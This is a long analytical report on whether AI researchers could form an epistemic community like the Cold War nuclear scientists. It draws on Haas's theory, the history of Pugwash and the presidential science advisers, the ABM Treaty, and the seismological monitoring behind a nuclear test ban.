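# Whether AI researchers could form an epistemic community like the nuclear scientists of the Cold War

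## What is an epistemic community?

An epistemic community is a network of experts whose shared knowledge shapes what governments do. Political scientists have applied the term to central bankers, ecologists and arms controllers, among others. It also fits, at least roughly, the physicists and seismologists who worked on the technical side of a nuclear test ban during the Cold War. American and Soviet scientists met to argue about whether instruments could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, which gave diplomats agreed facts, or at least a well-defined disagreement, to bargain over. Governments that wanted an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face factual questions of the same kind, but it is not obvious whom they would send to settle them.

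The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it.

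An AI agreement would most likely cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these models using processing power, or compute, which they measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Testers use structured tests called evaluations to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Inspectors might ask how much compute a company used, who has copies of the weights, and whether an evaluation would have caught a dangerous ability. Many of the people best able to answer these questions work for the companies being inspected.

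### Haas's definition

The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term in 1968, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013). The political scientist Ernst Haas brought the idea into the study of international relations, and his son Peter gave it the form that most scholars still use. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who are recognised as experts in some field and can speak with authority on what policymakers need to know about it.

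Members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They share values that give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and therefore which policies would change it. They also have their own common criteria for deciding what counts as knowledge in their field. Finally, they share a policy enterprise, which is a set of practices they direct at the problem because they believe this will make people better off.

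In Haas's ozone layer case, members of the community would have thought that protecting people and ecosystems from ultraviolet radiation was worth a considerable cost (values) and that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone (a causal belief). They would have settled disputes with measurements and chemical models of the atmosphere (tests of validity) and worked toward controls on chlorofluorocarbons (the policy enterprise).

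An epistemic community defines its own tests of validity, and Haas doubts that outsiders can always identify or apply them. Officials therefore mostly have to trust the experts' agreement. Haas's theory concerns the political influence of that agreement, and he allows that the experts may turn out to be wrong.

To separate epistemic communities from their neighbours, Haas asks what the members of each group have in common.

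| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Policy aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Common |
| Discipline or profession | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | None in common |
| Interest group or social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Common |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | None in common |

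Under this scheme, economists are a profession, but Keynesians could be an epistemic community because they share a view of how economies work and of what governments should do. Campaign networks also have a common aim, but Cross distinguishes them from epistemic communities by where that aim comes from. Campaigners start from ideals, corporations from self-interest and lobbies from a fixed agenda, whereas the experts' aim has to follow from what they know. The experts lose their authority if officials suspect another motive. International whaling policy involved all of these groups at once, with whale biologists, managers from the whaling industry and an environmentalist lobby each arguing their case.

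### How experts gain influence

Haas thinks a state may not know its interests on technical problems, although many theories of international relations presume that it knows and pursues them. An official who does not understand the ozone layer, for example, cannot say what the country should want from a negotiation about it. This uncertainty is worst where success depends on what other states choose to do and where an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. The official needs an account of how some process works and what would follow from interfering with it, and neither raw data nor guesses about a rival's intentions will help much. Officials do not always notice that they lack such an account. Haas observes that it often takes a crisis or other shock to break their habits, and sometimes the shock comes from the scientists' own findings.

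The experts whom officials consult then frame the problem by explaining its causes, tracing side effects into other areas of policy, and identifying who stands to win or lose. This can change what a government believes its own interests are. The experts also rule out some options, though officials still choose among the rest. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

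The experts' view lasts if it becomes routine in institutions. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in. When colleagues in several countries hold the same beliefs, which they may have picked up through journals, conferences and joint research, each can make the same case at home, and national policies begin to converge. A community within one country can also matter. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credited an American community, which was really several factions with some common ground, with a key role in spreading arms control ideas internationally.

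Later scholars asked when this works, and Cross collects their answers. Experts persuade more easily when they can reach all the decision makers who matter, when they arrive early enough to set the terms of the debate, and when their rivals are less united. It also helps if their goals fit the norms of existing institutions and if their subject is a natural system with respected quantitative data. Cross hypothesizes that a community's strength also depends largely on how cohesive it is, because officials give more weight to experts who present a united position.

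Reliable data looks easier to get for a nuclear test ban than for AI. Seismic signals can be measured, and the way they travel through the Earth does not change between rounds of talks. Compute can also be measured, but much of what governments would want to know about AI concerns how people and institutions will use it.

### Three cases

Haas found an early and favourable case in the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal states adopted in 1975 to limit pollution of the sea they share. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, found that the plan empowered a group of experts, who then steered their governments towards new objectives and, by allying across borders, helped bring national policies closer together. Other natural scientists worked with this ecological epistemic community without sharing all of its beliefs, so the coalition was wider than the community itself.

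The plan gave the experts their power, so the case is better evidence that an agreement can build a community than that a community can bring reluctant governments to an agreement. Converging policies also don't show that the sea became cleaner. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous and dependent on the viewpoint taken.

Climate scientists fit the definition only partly. They broadly share the causal belief that greenhouse gases from human activity warm the planet, they have common tests of validity, and since 1988 they have been able to advise governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But a climatologist can accept all of the physics and have no opinion on carbon taxes, or an unusual one on nuclear power. By the rule that Haas applies to economists, climate scientists as a whole are a discipline rather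 than an epistemic community. The smaller group that works on emissions targets and advises treaty negotiators is a better candidate.

Climate policy also shows that experts can agree long before governments act. Cross suggests that persuasion becomes harder as the economic cost of a policy change rises, and few changes cost more than replacing fossil fuels. Expert agreement can even work against a deal. Haas notes that negotiations over international commodity arrangements collapsed after a consensus emerged that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

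Researchers can appear to meet the definition of an epistemic community while having a financial stake in the policy they support. They might trust the same experiments, hold the same causal beliefs and want the same policy, but draw their salaries from firms that the policy would enrich. In Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Corporate atmospheric scientists passed something like this test in the ozone case, when they kept to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs.

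So industry pay does not disqualify anyone. But an outside official can use the test to tell an expert from a lobbyist only when the evidence conflicts with the employer's interest. A company scientist who judges the company's new model safe enough to sell may be right, but that judgement alone does not show that the scientist is independent.

### Do experts lead, or follow?

The most damaging objection is that leaders pick advisers who already agree with them, then make the decisions they would have made anyway. Haas offers considerable support for this view. He cites studies that found scientists' effect on American policy to be small and short-lived at best. Where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. Some officials ask for advice to legitimise a policy they have already chosen, and later to spread the blame if it fails. John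 Ikenberry, a contributor to the 1992 issue, studied the economists who helped plan the post-war economy, and Haas concludes from his study that experts could agree only on matters well away from political conflict.

Cross summarises other critics who dispute particular steps in the account. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think that it exaggerates how easily experts reach decision-makers. Toke adds that governments may know more than specialists about managing a crisis. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts end up bargaining and building coalitions like any other political actor. Krebs also asks whether experts simply reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. This is probably the most awkward question for any dialogue between rivals, because two delegations of scientists might each only restate their government's position in technical language.

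Haas accepts that power sets limits but replies that it leaves room for experts to influence policy. Leaders who are unsure which policy would serve even their own political interests cannot choose advisers for their agreement. Experts whom leaders call in for political cover may push policy towards goals the leaders never intended, and delegated authority can persist after the crisis has passed. Haas also accepts that social background affects expert advice, but not that it affects all advice in the same way or permanently, and the corporate ozone scientists are again the example. Haas would have researchers show a community's influence in a given case by establishing what its members believed, comparing countries and periods in which it was active with those in which it was not, and identifying the outcomes that its influence ruled out.

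The point about uncertain leaders is persuasive, but it applies only while an issue is new. Once a government has decided that AI is a race it must win, it can choose advisers on that basis. The point about experts who outgrow their brief shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that it is common. The research also has a selection problem, because scholars who start from a successful agreement and look back for the experts behind it will miss the cases where experts agreed and nobody listened. In at least one of the later studies, on European acid rain policy, Anthony Zito deliberately chose an easy case.

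### AI researchers and the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from such comparisons, on subjects from the secrecy of the wartime bomb project to the liability rules for power stations. Scientists as an organised group have a fairly small place in this literature, and come up mainly where formal verification, the checking of compliance by means that the other side can trust, seems infeasible. Hatz lists a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas on military AI among the works that turn instead to norms, transparency and expert communities.

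*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, compares the two expert communities more directly. McNamara sees a strong parallel but thinks the AI community is closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were. McNamara argues that AI experts can still influence policy, citing their criticism of voluntary safety guidelines in the United States, which contributed to binding federal rules in October 2023. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules in January 2025. In Haas's terms, the experts had framed the problem, but their view had not become established in institutions.

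The organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023, have cited Cold War cooperation as a precedent. Haydn Belfield has analysed AI workers partly as an epistemic community.

Many people doubt that nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. Hatz collects their reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, software is hard to detect, private firms do much of the work, development is fast and unpredictable, and experts disagree about the risks. AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Even the most popular technical parallel, between uranium and the advanced chips that supply compute, is limited, because chips emit no radiation that could reveal them, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a model's weights, which others can then copy.

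The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to a different part of the analogy, the image of sudden annihilation. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The article argues that nuclear winter, the long disruption of the climate that could follow a nuclear war, is a better comparison because AI's effects are likely to spread through social systems in complex and uncertain ways. If so, the case for expert advice is stronger, because in Haas's account officials turn to experts when nobody can fully estimate the consequences.

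Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful without close similarity, since learning that a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems fair, and several of the doubts concern the technologies more than the people who study them. AI researchers' commercial ties and their disagreement about risk, however, bear directly on whether they could meet Haas's definition. Officials would have to believe that the researchers' policy aims come from their knowledge and not from their employers, and the researchers would need to share causal beliefs about how advanced AI might do harm.

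## How did nuclear scientists gain influence over governments?

By the late 1950s, the American scientists who advised on nuclear weapons had a say in what presidents proposed to the Soviet Union, even though they quarrelled in public and many of them were paid by the weapons programme. Their influence began in the wartime laboratories, where they had learned things that no official knew.

### Knowledge from the war

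In March 1943 the US government created the Los Alamos laboratory to design an atomic bomb and made the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer its director. The German-born physicist Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division. Physics Today's *Hans in war and peace* explains that this division had heavy responsibilities because experiments could not yet supply many of the facts the designers needed. After the war, the people who had done the division's calculations were almost the only ones who could tell an official what a new weapon would do, and secrecy laws kept that knowledge from spreading.

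Nuclear scientists' knowledge alone did not give them influence. In July 1945 about seventy scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering public terms of surrender. Truman probably never saw it. A panel of four scientists with access to officials, including Oppenheimer, had already told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

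The government kept recruiting physicists for military studies after the war. Adler mentions Project Charles, which took twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to work on air defence. They concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly. Decades later, experience in a wartime laboratory or one of these studies was still a useful qualification for a science adviser, so scientists usually came to advise on limiting weapons by first working on them.

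### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in 1947. According to von Hippel (2024), he was the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons policy for five years. The committee gave scientists a formal role in advising the government, but officials could still overrule them. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead.

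The committee had both moral objections to the hydrogen bomb and technical doubts about it. The technical doubts mostly faded in 1951, when the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Bethe returned to Los Alamos to help build the weapon, though he still opposed its development, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* describes how the committee's report deepened a split between scientists who wanted the bomb and those who thought that declining to build it would show that the United States wanted to end the arms race.

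In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a security hearing on Oppenheimer. The charges included his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he would feel more secure if public matters rested in other hands. The commission voted to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his career as an adviser because he could no longer read the documents that advice depended on. Secrecy made cleared scientists hard to replace, but it also let officials end any one scientist's advisory role by withdrawing a clearance. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death.

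### The President's Science Advisory Committee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower responded by moving an existing committee of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, and he appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his full-time science adviser. Adler lists eighteen original members, among them Bethe, the physicist Isidor Rabi and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Some came from industry, including Edwin Land, who ran the camera company Polaroid, and Emanuel Piore, who directed research at IBM.

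The committee gave Eisenhower a second opinion on nuclear testing, which he had previously heard about mostly from the Atomic Energy Commission and its allies. In June 1957, Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who had founded the Livermore weapons laboratory together, told him that further tests would lead to "clean" bombs with very little fallout and that a test ban would prevent their development. The new committee included people who knew the weapons as well as Teller did and disagreed with him. In the spring of 1958, it advised Eisenhower that a halt to testing would leave the United States with a technical advantage. A president could use this argument from national interest against generals who would have dismissed a moral appeal.

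Nobody had settled whether one side could catch the other cheating on a nuclear test ban. Panofsky (2005), in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*, recalls that Eisenhower embraced an "idealistic concept": scientists from the rival states would first agree on how to monitor a ban, and politicians would negotiate afterwards. The 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva put this idea into practice.

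Some advisers had changed their minds while doing military work. Wiesner had been staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of how the United States could survive a nuclear attack. In a passage Adler quotes, he says its conclusions persuaded him that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. As long as the Soviet Union matched American efforts, a major war would kill enormous numbers of people however much the United States spent on defence. This reasoning and his work on the committee led him to support disarmament.

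The quarrel with Teller continued over the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, finds that many elite physicists used their influence after Sputnik to press for research funding and arms control, and that their push for arms control culminated in the treaty's ratification in 1963. Teller testified against it in the Senate. He and Bethe had the same training and accepted the same kinds of evidence, but they wanted different policies and judged the Soviet threat differently. In Haas's scheme, they shared a discipline but did not belong to the same epistemic community. Politicians could therefore choose which physicists to listen to, and a senator who disliked the treaty could quote a famous one against it.

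Scientists also lost their advisory role in the White House. President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after scientists connected with it had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

### Pugwash

Scientists developed a channel outside government for regular talks between Americans and Soviets, which posts in Washington had not provided. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that called for an end to the arms race and asked scientists to meet. Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists had signed it. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one of the conferences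 that grew out of it.

A committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. From 1961, working groups studied particular problems in more detail. Participants were supposed to pass findings and ideas quietly to their governments, so the meetings were useful only if they had access to officials. Wiesner, for instance, attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later.

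The organisers had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while critics in the West called them naive or worse. They were careful even with the word "peace", which Western governments associated with Soviet propaganda. Senior British and American members tried to invite Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to the establishment. These guests made the claim of neutrality more believable and could also help the group reach government officials. But the physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped to plan the first conference, stepped back early on because he feared that his left-wing politics would damage its reputation.

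### Adler's argument

Adler's 1992 article combines these points into one explanation of how arms control ideas reached the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. In Adler's account, leaders' expectations of such a war, and of attempts to control it, therefore depended on abstract theories and models supplied by experts.

In the first stage, a group of American physicists and strategists worked out the ideas. The physicists had experience of weapons and advisory work. Many of the strategists were at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force had helped to set up. There, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles before they left the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed arms control as reciprocal measures between enemies who both wanted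 to avoid war.

This work led to the doctrine of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a crisis. The doctrine implies that each side should want the other's retaliatory weapons to survive an attack. Adler notes that most senior officers thought this odd, since it seemed to mean that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

The doctrine also gave a reason to ban defences, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still ruin the attacker's cities with the remaining 100, so attacking would be suicidal. If both sides had a defence that could stop 100 missiles, it would be of little use against an opening salvo of 1,000 but could stop the entire weakened reply. Each side would then have a reason to fire first in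 a crisis and to build more missiles in calmer times.

In the second stage, the American government adopted these ideas over rival ones. Some strategists thought a country could win a nuclear war by attacking military targets and defending itself. Peace groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy wanted much more radical change, although they sometimes supported arms control. The arms controllers had the advantage of being close to government decisions. They sat on the science advisory committee, and after 1961 they worked in the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

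The ideas then had to reach the Soviet Union. Western participants in earlier talks had often expected to win over their Eastern counterparts by logical argument, but persuading them took far longer. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it and said that defence was moral. Meanwhile, American scientists kept making the argument to Soviet academicians at Pugwash and in a smaller US–Soviet study group. Adler called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" for such connections.

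Five years after that exchange, the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each of them to two missile defence sites. Adler argues that the idea lasted because officials on both sides built their plans and expectations around it once it was part of a treaty. He compares the whole process to evolution, because new ideas appear, governments select some of them, and those ideas spread.

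On this account, the most important community was a national one. Soviet scientists had to understand the theory and be able to explain it to their own leaders, but they did not have to help invent it. This is easier to achieve than a single community with equal members in both countries.

### How much did the scientists cause?

Adler shows that the ideas existed before the treaty and that people who held them were in a position to pass them on. It is harder to show that the treaty would have failed without those ideas. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that Pugwash worked informally and that many relevant records remain classified. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

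Some of the evidence cited for Pugwash's influence is weak. Heads of state sent messages of support to its conferences, and Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev both acknowledged its work, but politicians can easily praise a group without acting on its advice. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* is stronger evidence because it traces how the scientists' ideas entered Soviet politics and examines who had power there. Evangelista argues that Pugwash played a role in preparing the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Critics have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet Union certainly tried to influence Western debates about peace, but Kraft and colleagues think its effect on policy is far from clear.

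Leaders also had reasons for arms control that had little to do with scientists. Protests against fallout pushed Eisenhower towards talks on nuclear testing he had not been inclined to seek. American governments hoped that agreements would ease the contest over Germany and slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Missile defence also met opposition at home. Wilson (2014), in *Insiders and outsiders*, describes how arms control experts rallied with residents who did not want missile sites in their neighbourhoods, while also criticising the policy before Congress and using their White House connections. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the system.

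Wilson's research also raises doubts about how united the experts were. It presents early arms control as "highly local and contingent", with stability meaning different things to different people. *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, contrasts two of these meanings. Strategic analysts preferred a static balance in which each side deterred the other. Wiesner, a control systems engineer by training, wanted comprehensive agreements that would correct the arms race over time, like a feedback mechanism. Adler accepts that the community consisted of factions. But if its members disagreed about what stability meant, they shared less of a causal theory than Haas's definition seems to require. The vagueness may even have helped, since people could support the same treaty for different reasons.

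The evidence suggests that scientists shaped the terms of the agreements and gave both governments a way to justify them. It is much less clear that they made either government want an agreement.

### Did the advisers serve the weapons industry?

Wilson (2025), in *Strange stability*, challenges the idea that these scientists restrained the arms race at all. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette (*Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, 2025) that the leading advisers represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, whose interests shaped their arguments. American strategists had talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and they then applied the theory flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Wilson calls these advisers "R&D elites" because they always argued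 for more research and development.

Wilson interprets the advisers' treatment of disarmament the same way. They said that nobody could verify the abolition of nuclear weapons or erase the knowledge of how to make them. In a disarmed world, the first country to rearm would have a large advantage, so disarmament would be unstable. Wilson points out that this conclusion suited military research organisations. That doesn't make it wrong, and the problem of rearmament would exist whoever paid the advisers.

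According to Matias's (2026) review of *Strange Stability*, these advisers favoured a policy the book calls "development without deployment", in which a government keeps funding research on a weapon but does not put it into service. An adviser could therefore publicly criticise a new weapon without threatening the research contracts behind it. According to Publishers Weekly's (2025) review, the advisers similarly criticised policy on technical grounds that tended to show why their own research needed more money.

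Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin are the best-known example. In 1968 they published an article in *Scientific American* against the planned American missile defence, and it became a model for later scientists seeking to serve the public interest. Matias reports Wilson's account that the two men had submitted a draft supporting the system and that the magazine's editors pushed them towards opposing it. Bethe and Garwin also held contracts with weapons makers at the time.

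Wilson repeated his case against Bethe and Garwin in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, and it drew an angry response. The Bulletin's *Hans Bethe* page lists four replies. Frank von Hippel's title calls the article an attack on the two men's integrity, and Tom Garwin's calls it "false and incoherent vilification". In the Bulletin (2026), the historian Barton Bernstein disputes Wilson's reading of particular documents. Wilson is certain that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence in 1960, but Bernstein finds Bethe's letter very ambiguous and thinks Bethe may well have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.

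Bernstein's objection matters for Bethe's reputation, but Wilson's larger argument does not depend on one budget letter. That argument is weakest on motive, because physicists who had seen Germany and then the Soviet Union work on the bomb could have believed in military research without being paid to, and a contract does not show whether the belief or the money came first. Bethe and Garwin seem to have passed Haas's test for telling experts from interest groups when they opposed the missile defence, since contractors would have earned far more from building it than from studying it. But the test was easy to pass if the research money was safe either way.

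The Partial Test Ban Treaty fits Wilson's pattern quite well. The laboratories moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. The treaty still reduced fallout, which was what much of the public had asked for. Wilson also says that many of the financial arrangements were hidden from the public, so readers of a famous physicist's article on missile defence could not take into account a contract they didn't know about.

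### Six conditions for influence

The American experience suggests six conditions that help experts influence an agreement between rival states. This report draws the list from the history above, and neither Haas nor Adler proposes it.

1. Needed knowledge: officials must need something that the experts know and be unable to get it elsewhere. Secrecy gave the physicists this position, and so did the lack of experience with nuclear war. Matias cites Commander Michael Axel's observation that policymakers lean on experts' forecasts when a weapon is rarely used. Officials would have more sources of evidence about a technology in everyday use.

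2. A seat in government: experts need regular access to the people who decide. It also has to survive disagreement, because an adviser who can be removed for giving unwelcome advice has a reason not to give it.

3. Shared methods: experts on both sides must accept the same ways of testing a factual claim. They can disagree about policy, as Bethe and Teller did, provided that a measurement or calculation could show one of them to be wrong.

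4. A counterpart abroad: the rival state must have experts who can follow the argument and reach their own leaders. A Soviet physicist who agreed with every word at Pugwash but knew nobody in Moscow could not have done much with it.

5. A measurable question: at least part of the political dispute must turn on something that instruments can settle. Seismologists could study whether a network of stations would detect an underground test, but they had no instrument for Soviet intentions.

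6. Political demand: leaders must want an agreement, or face enough pressure to look for one. Scientists can add to this pressure, as they did in the campaign against missile defence, but protest and fear of war did much of the work.

The ABM Treaty only partly met the condition that the question be measurable. Each government could count the other's launchers and radars, but nobody could measure stability, so experts can sometimes have influence with a weaker factual basis than they had for the test ban. The six conditions also come from a handful of American cases, and a community that met all of them might still fail to gain influence.

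Financial independence is not on the list. If Wilson is right, the advisers had influence without it, and their contracts may even have helped them stay close to people in power. Governments can listen to experts who have a stake in the answer, but this raises their risk of getting bad advice.

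## How did seismology let rivals check a test ban?

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away, so one country can check on another's tests without entering its territory. Seismology, the study of these waves, gave American and Soviet scientists a physical signal to measure and argue about, but they still took about thirty years to produce estimates that both governments could accept. They reached an agreement in 1958, found within months that it was too optimistic, and a year later were accusing each other of distorting the data.

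### Detection, identification and yield

Seismologists monitoring a test ban have to detect a signal, work out whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it and, if the treaty limits the size of tests, estimate the explosion's yield.

A seismometer can detect an event only if the event's waves stand out from the constant background shaking of the ground. The P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior, arrives first. Waves weaken with distance, so a network needs many stations in quiet places to detect small explosions.

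Identification is harder, because thousands of earthquakes a year are about as strong as a small nuclear test. In 1958 seismologists relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push first, whereas an earthquake usually produces a push at some stations and a pull at others. If the signal is weak, however, noise can hide the initial push, and an analyst who sees only the pull that follows may mistake the explosion for an earthquake. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, an American detection system of the period could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with near certainty but could not identify them as nuclear.

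Only radioactive debris could prove that an underground explosion was nuclear. After the first American test deep underground, investigators took more than two months to find any, although they knew exactly where to look.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, a measure of signal strength on which each additional unit means a wave ten times larger. They convert magnitude into kilotons with a formula that depends on the local rock.

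### The Geneva Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts, which Eisenhower had wanted before any political talks, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the American scientists involved.

James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western panel. The other Americans were the physicists Robert Bacher, who somewhat favoured a test ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed one and fell seriously ill during the conference. Britain sent John Cockcroft and William Penney, France sent Yves Rocard and Canada sent Ormond Solandt. Bethe and several seismologists came as advisers.

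The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, who included the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, the physicist Igor Tamm and the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent experts. Semen Tsarapkin, a full member of the Soviet delegation, was a senior diplomat. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was crucial in deciding the Eastern position. The only diplomats on the American side were junior ones serving as advisers. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the American scientists to treat the work as purely technical.

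Designing a monitoring network required political and military judgement as well as technical skill. No affordable network would detect every explosion, so someone had to decide how large a test could be allowed to go undetected, and the scientists decided because the US government never did.

They also had very little evidence. The United States had fired only one nuclear device deep underground, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. Stations up to about 650 miles away recorded it, as did two farther away. The most distant was in Alaska, and the staff there might not have noticed the signal without advance warning.

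The two sides nevertheless negotiated a single design for a network of control posts, stations that would monitor for tests on behalf of an international organisation.

| Design | Control posts | Performance against underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
| First Western design | About 650 | Would identify 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
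| Agreed system | 160–170 on land, about 10 on ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion |

The agreed posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and farther apart elsewhere, each with about thirty specialists. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 events a year, each equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, would remain unidentified. Inspectors could visit the sites of these events.

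Herbert Scoville, a Western adviser at the conference, thought the Soviet side had made real concessions. According to his *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, it accepted 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, the principle of inspection, and flights to collect radioactive debris. It also changed its position in response to evidence about the range at which sound waves in the air could be used to detect explosions. Soviet theory gave a very long range, but three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that it was much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes.

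Each side still hid what its own detection system could do. Fedorov announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the current American series in the Pacific, and gave the time of each. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off. The Western scientists concluded that the list came from a source other than the methods under discussion, possibly intercepted radio messages.

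### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958 the United States set off seven underground explosions as part of a test series called Hardtack II. When American seismologists compared the new records with Rainier's, they found that the stations that had recorded Rainier tended to give high readings. Three stations at similar distances had not recorded it, and the original analysts had ignored them. The seismologists cut their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

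The change was well within the stated margin of error of 0.4 either way, and the scientists who first briefed the negotiators did not think it very important. But earthquakes of magnitude 4.06 are several times as common as those of 4.25, so a small explosion could now be confused with far more natural events. The first motion was also weaker than expected. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from December 1958, records a working group's conclusion that the claims made at Geneva for 5 kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". The network could still detect explosions almost as well as before, but it would leave at least ten times as many events unidentified, or between 200 and 1,000 a year.

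Another setback came when Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to evade the network. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, calculated that a bomb fired in a large enough underground cavity would press on the walls so gently that the rock would spring back instead of cracking. This would muffle, or "decouple", the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 300. A 300-kiloton explosion might then look like a one-kiloton explosion, if someone could dig such a large cavity in secret.

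Bethe had argued at Geneva that decoupling would not work. He now accepted Latter's theory, although it weakened the case for the test ban he wanted. By Haas's test, this is good evidence that Bethe was acting as an expert rather than a campaigner. The public could not judge the theory until October 1959 because the government kept it secret, partly for fear of teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat.

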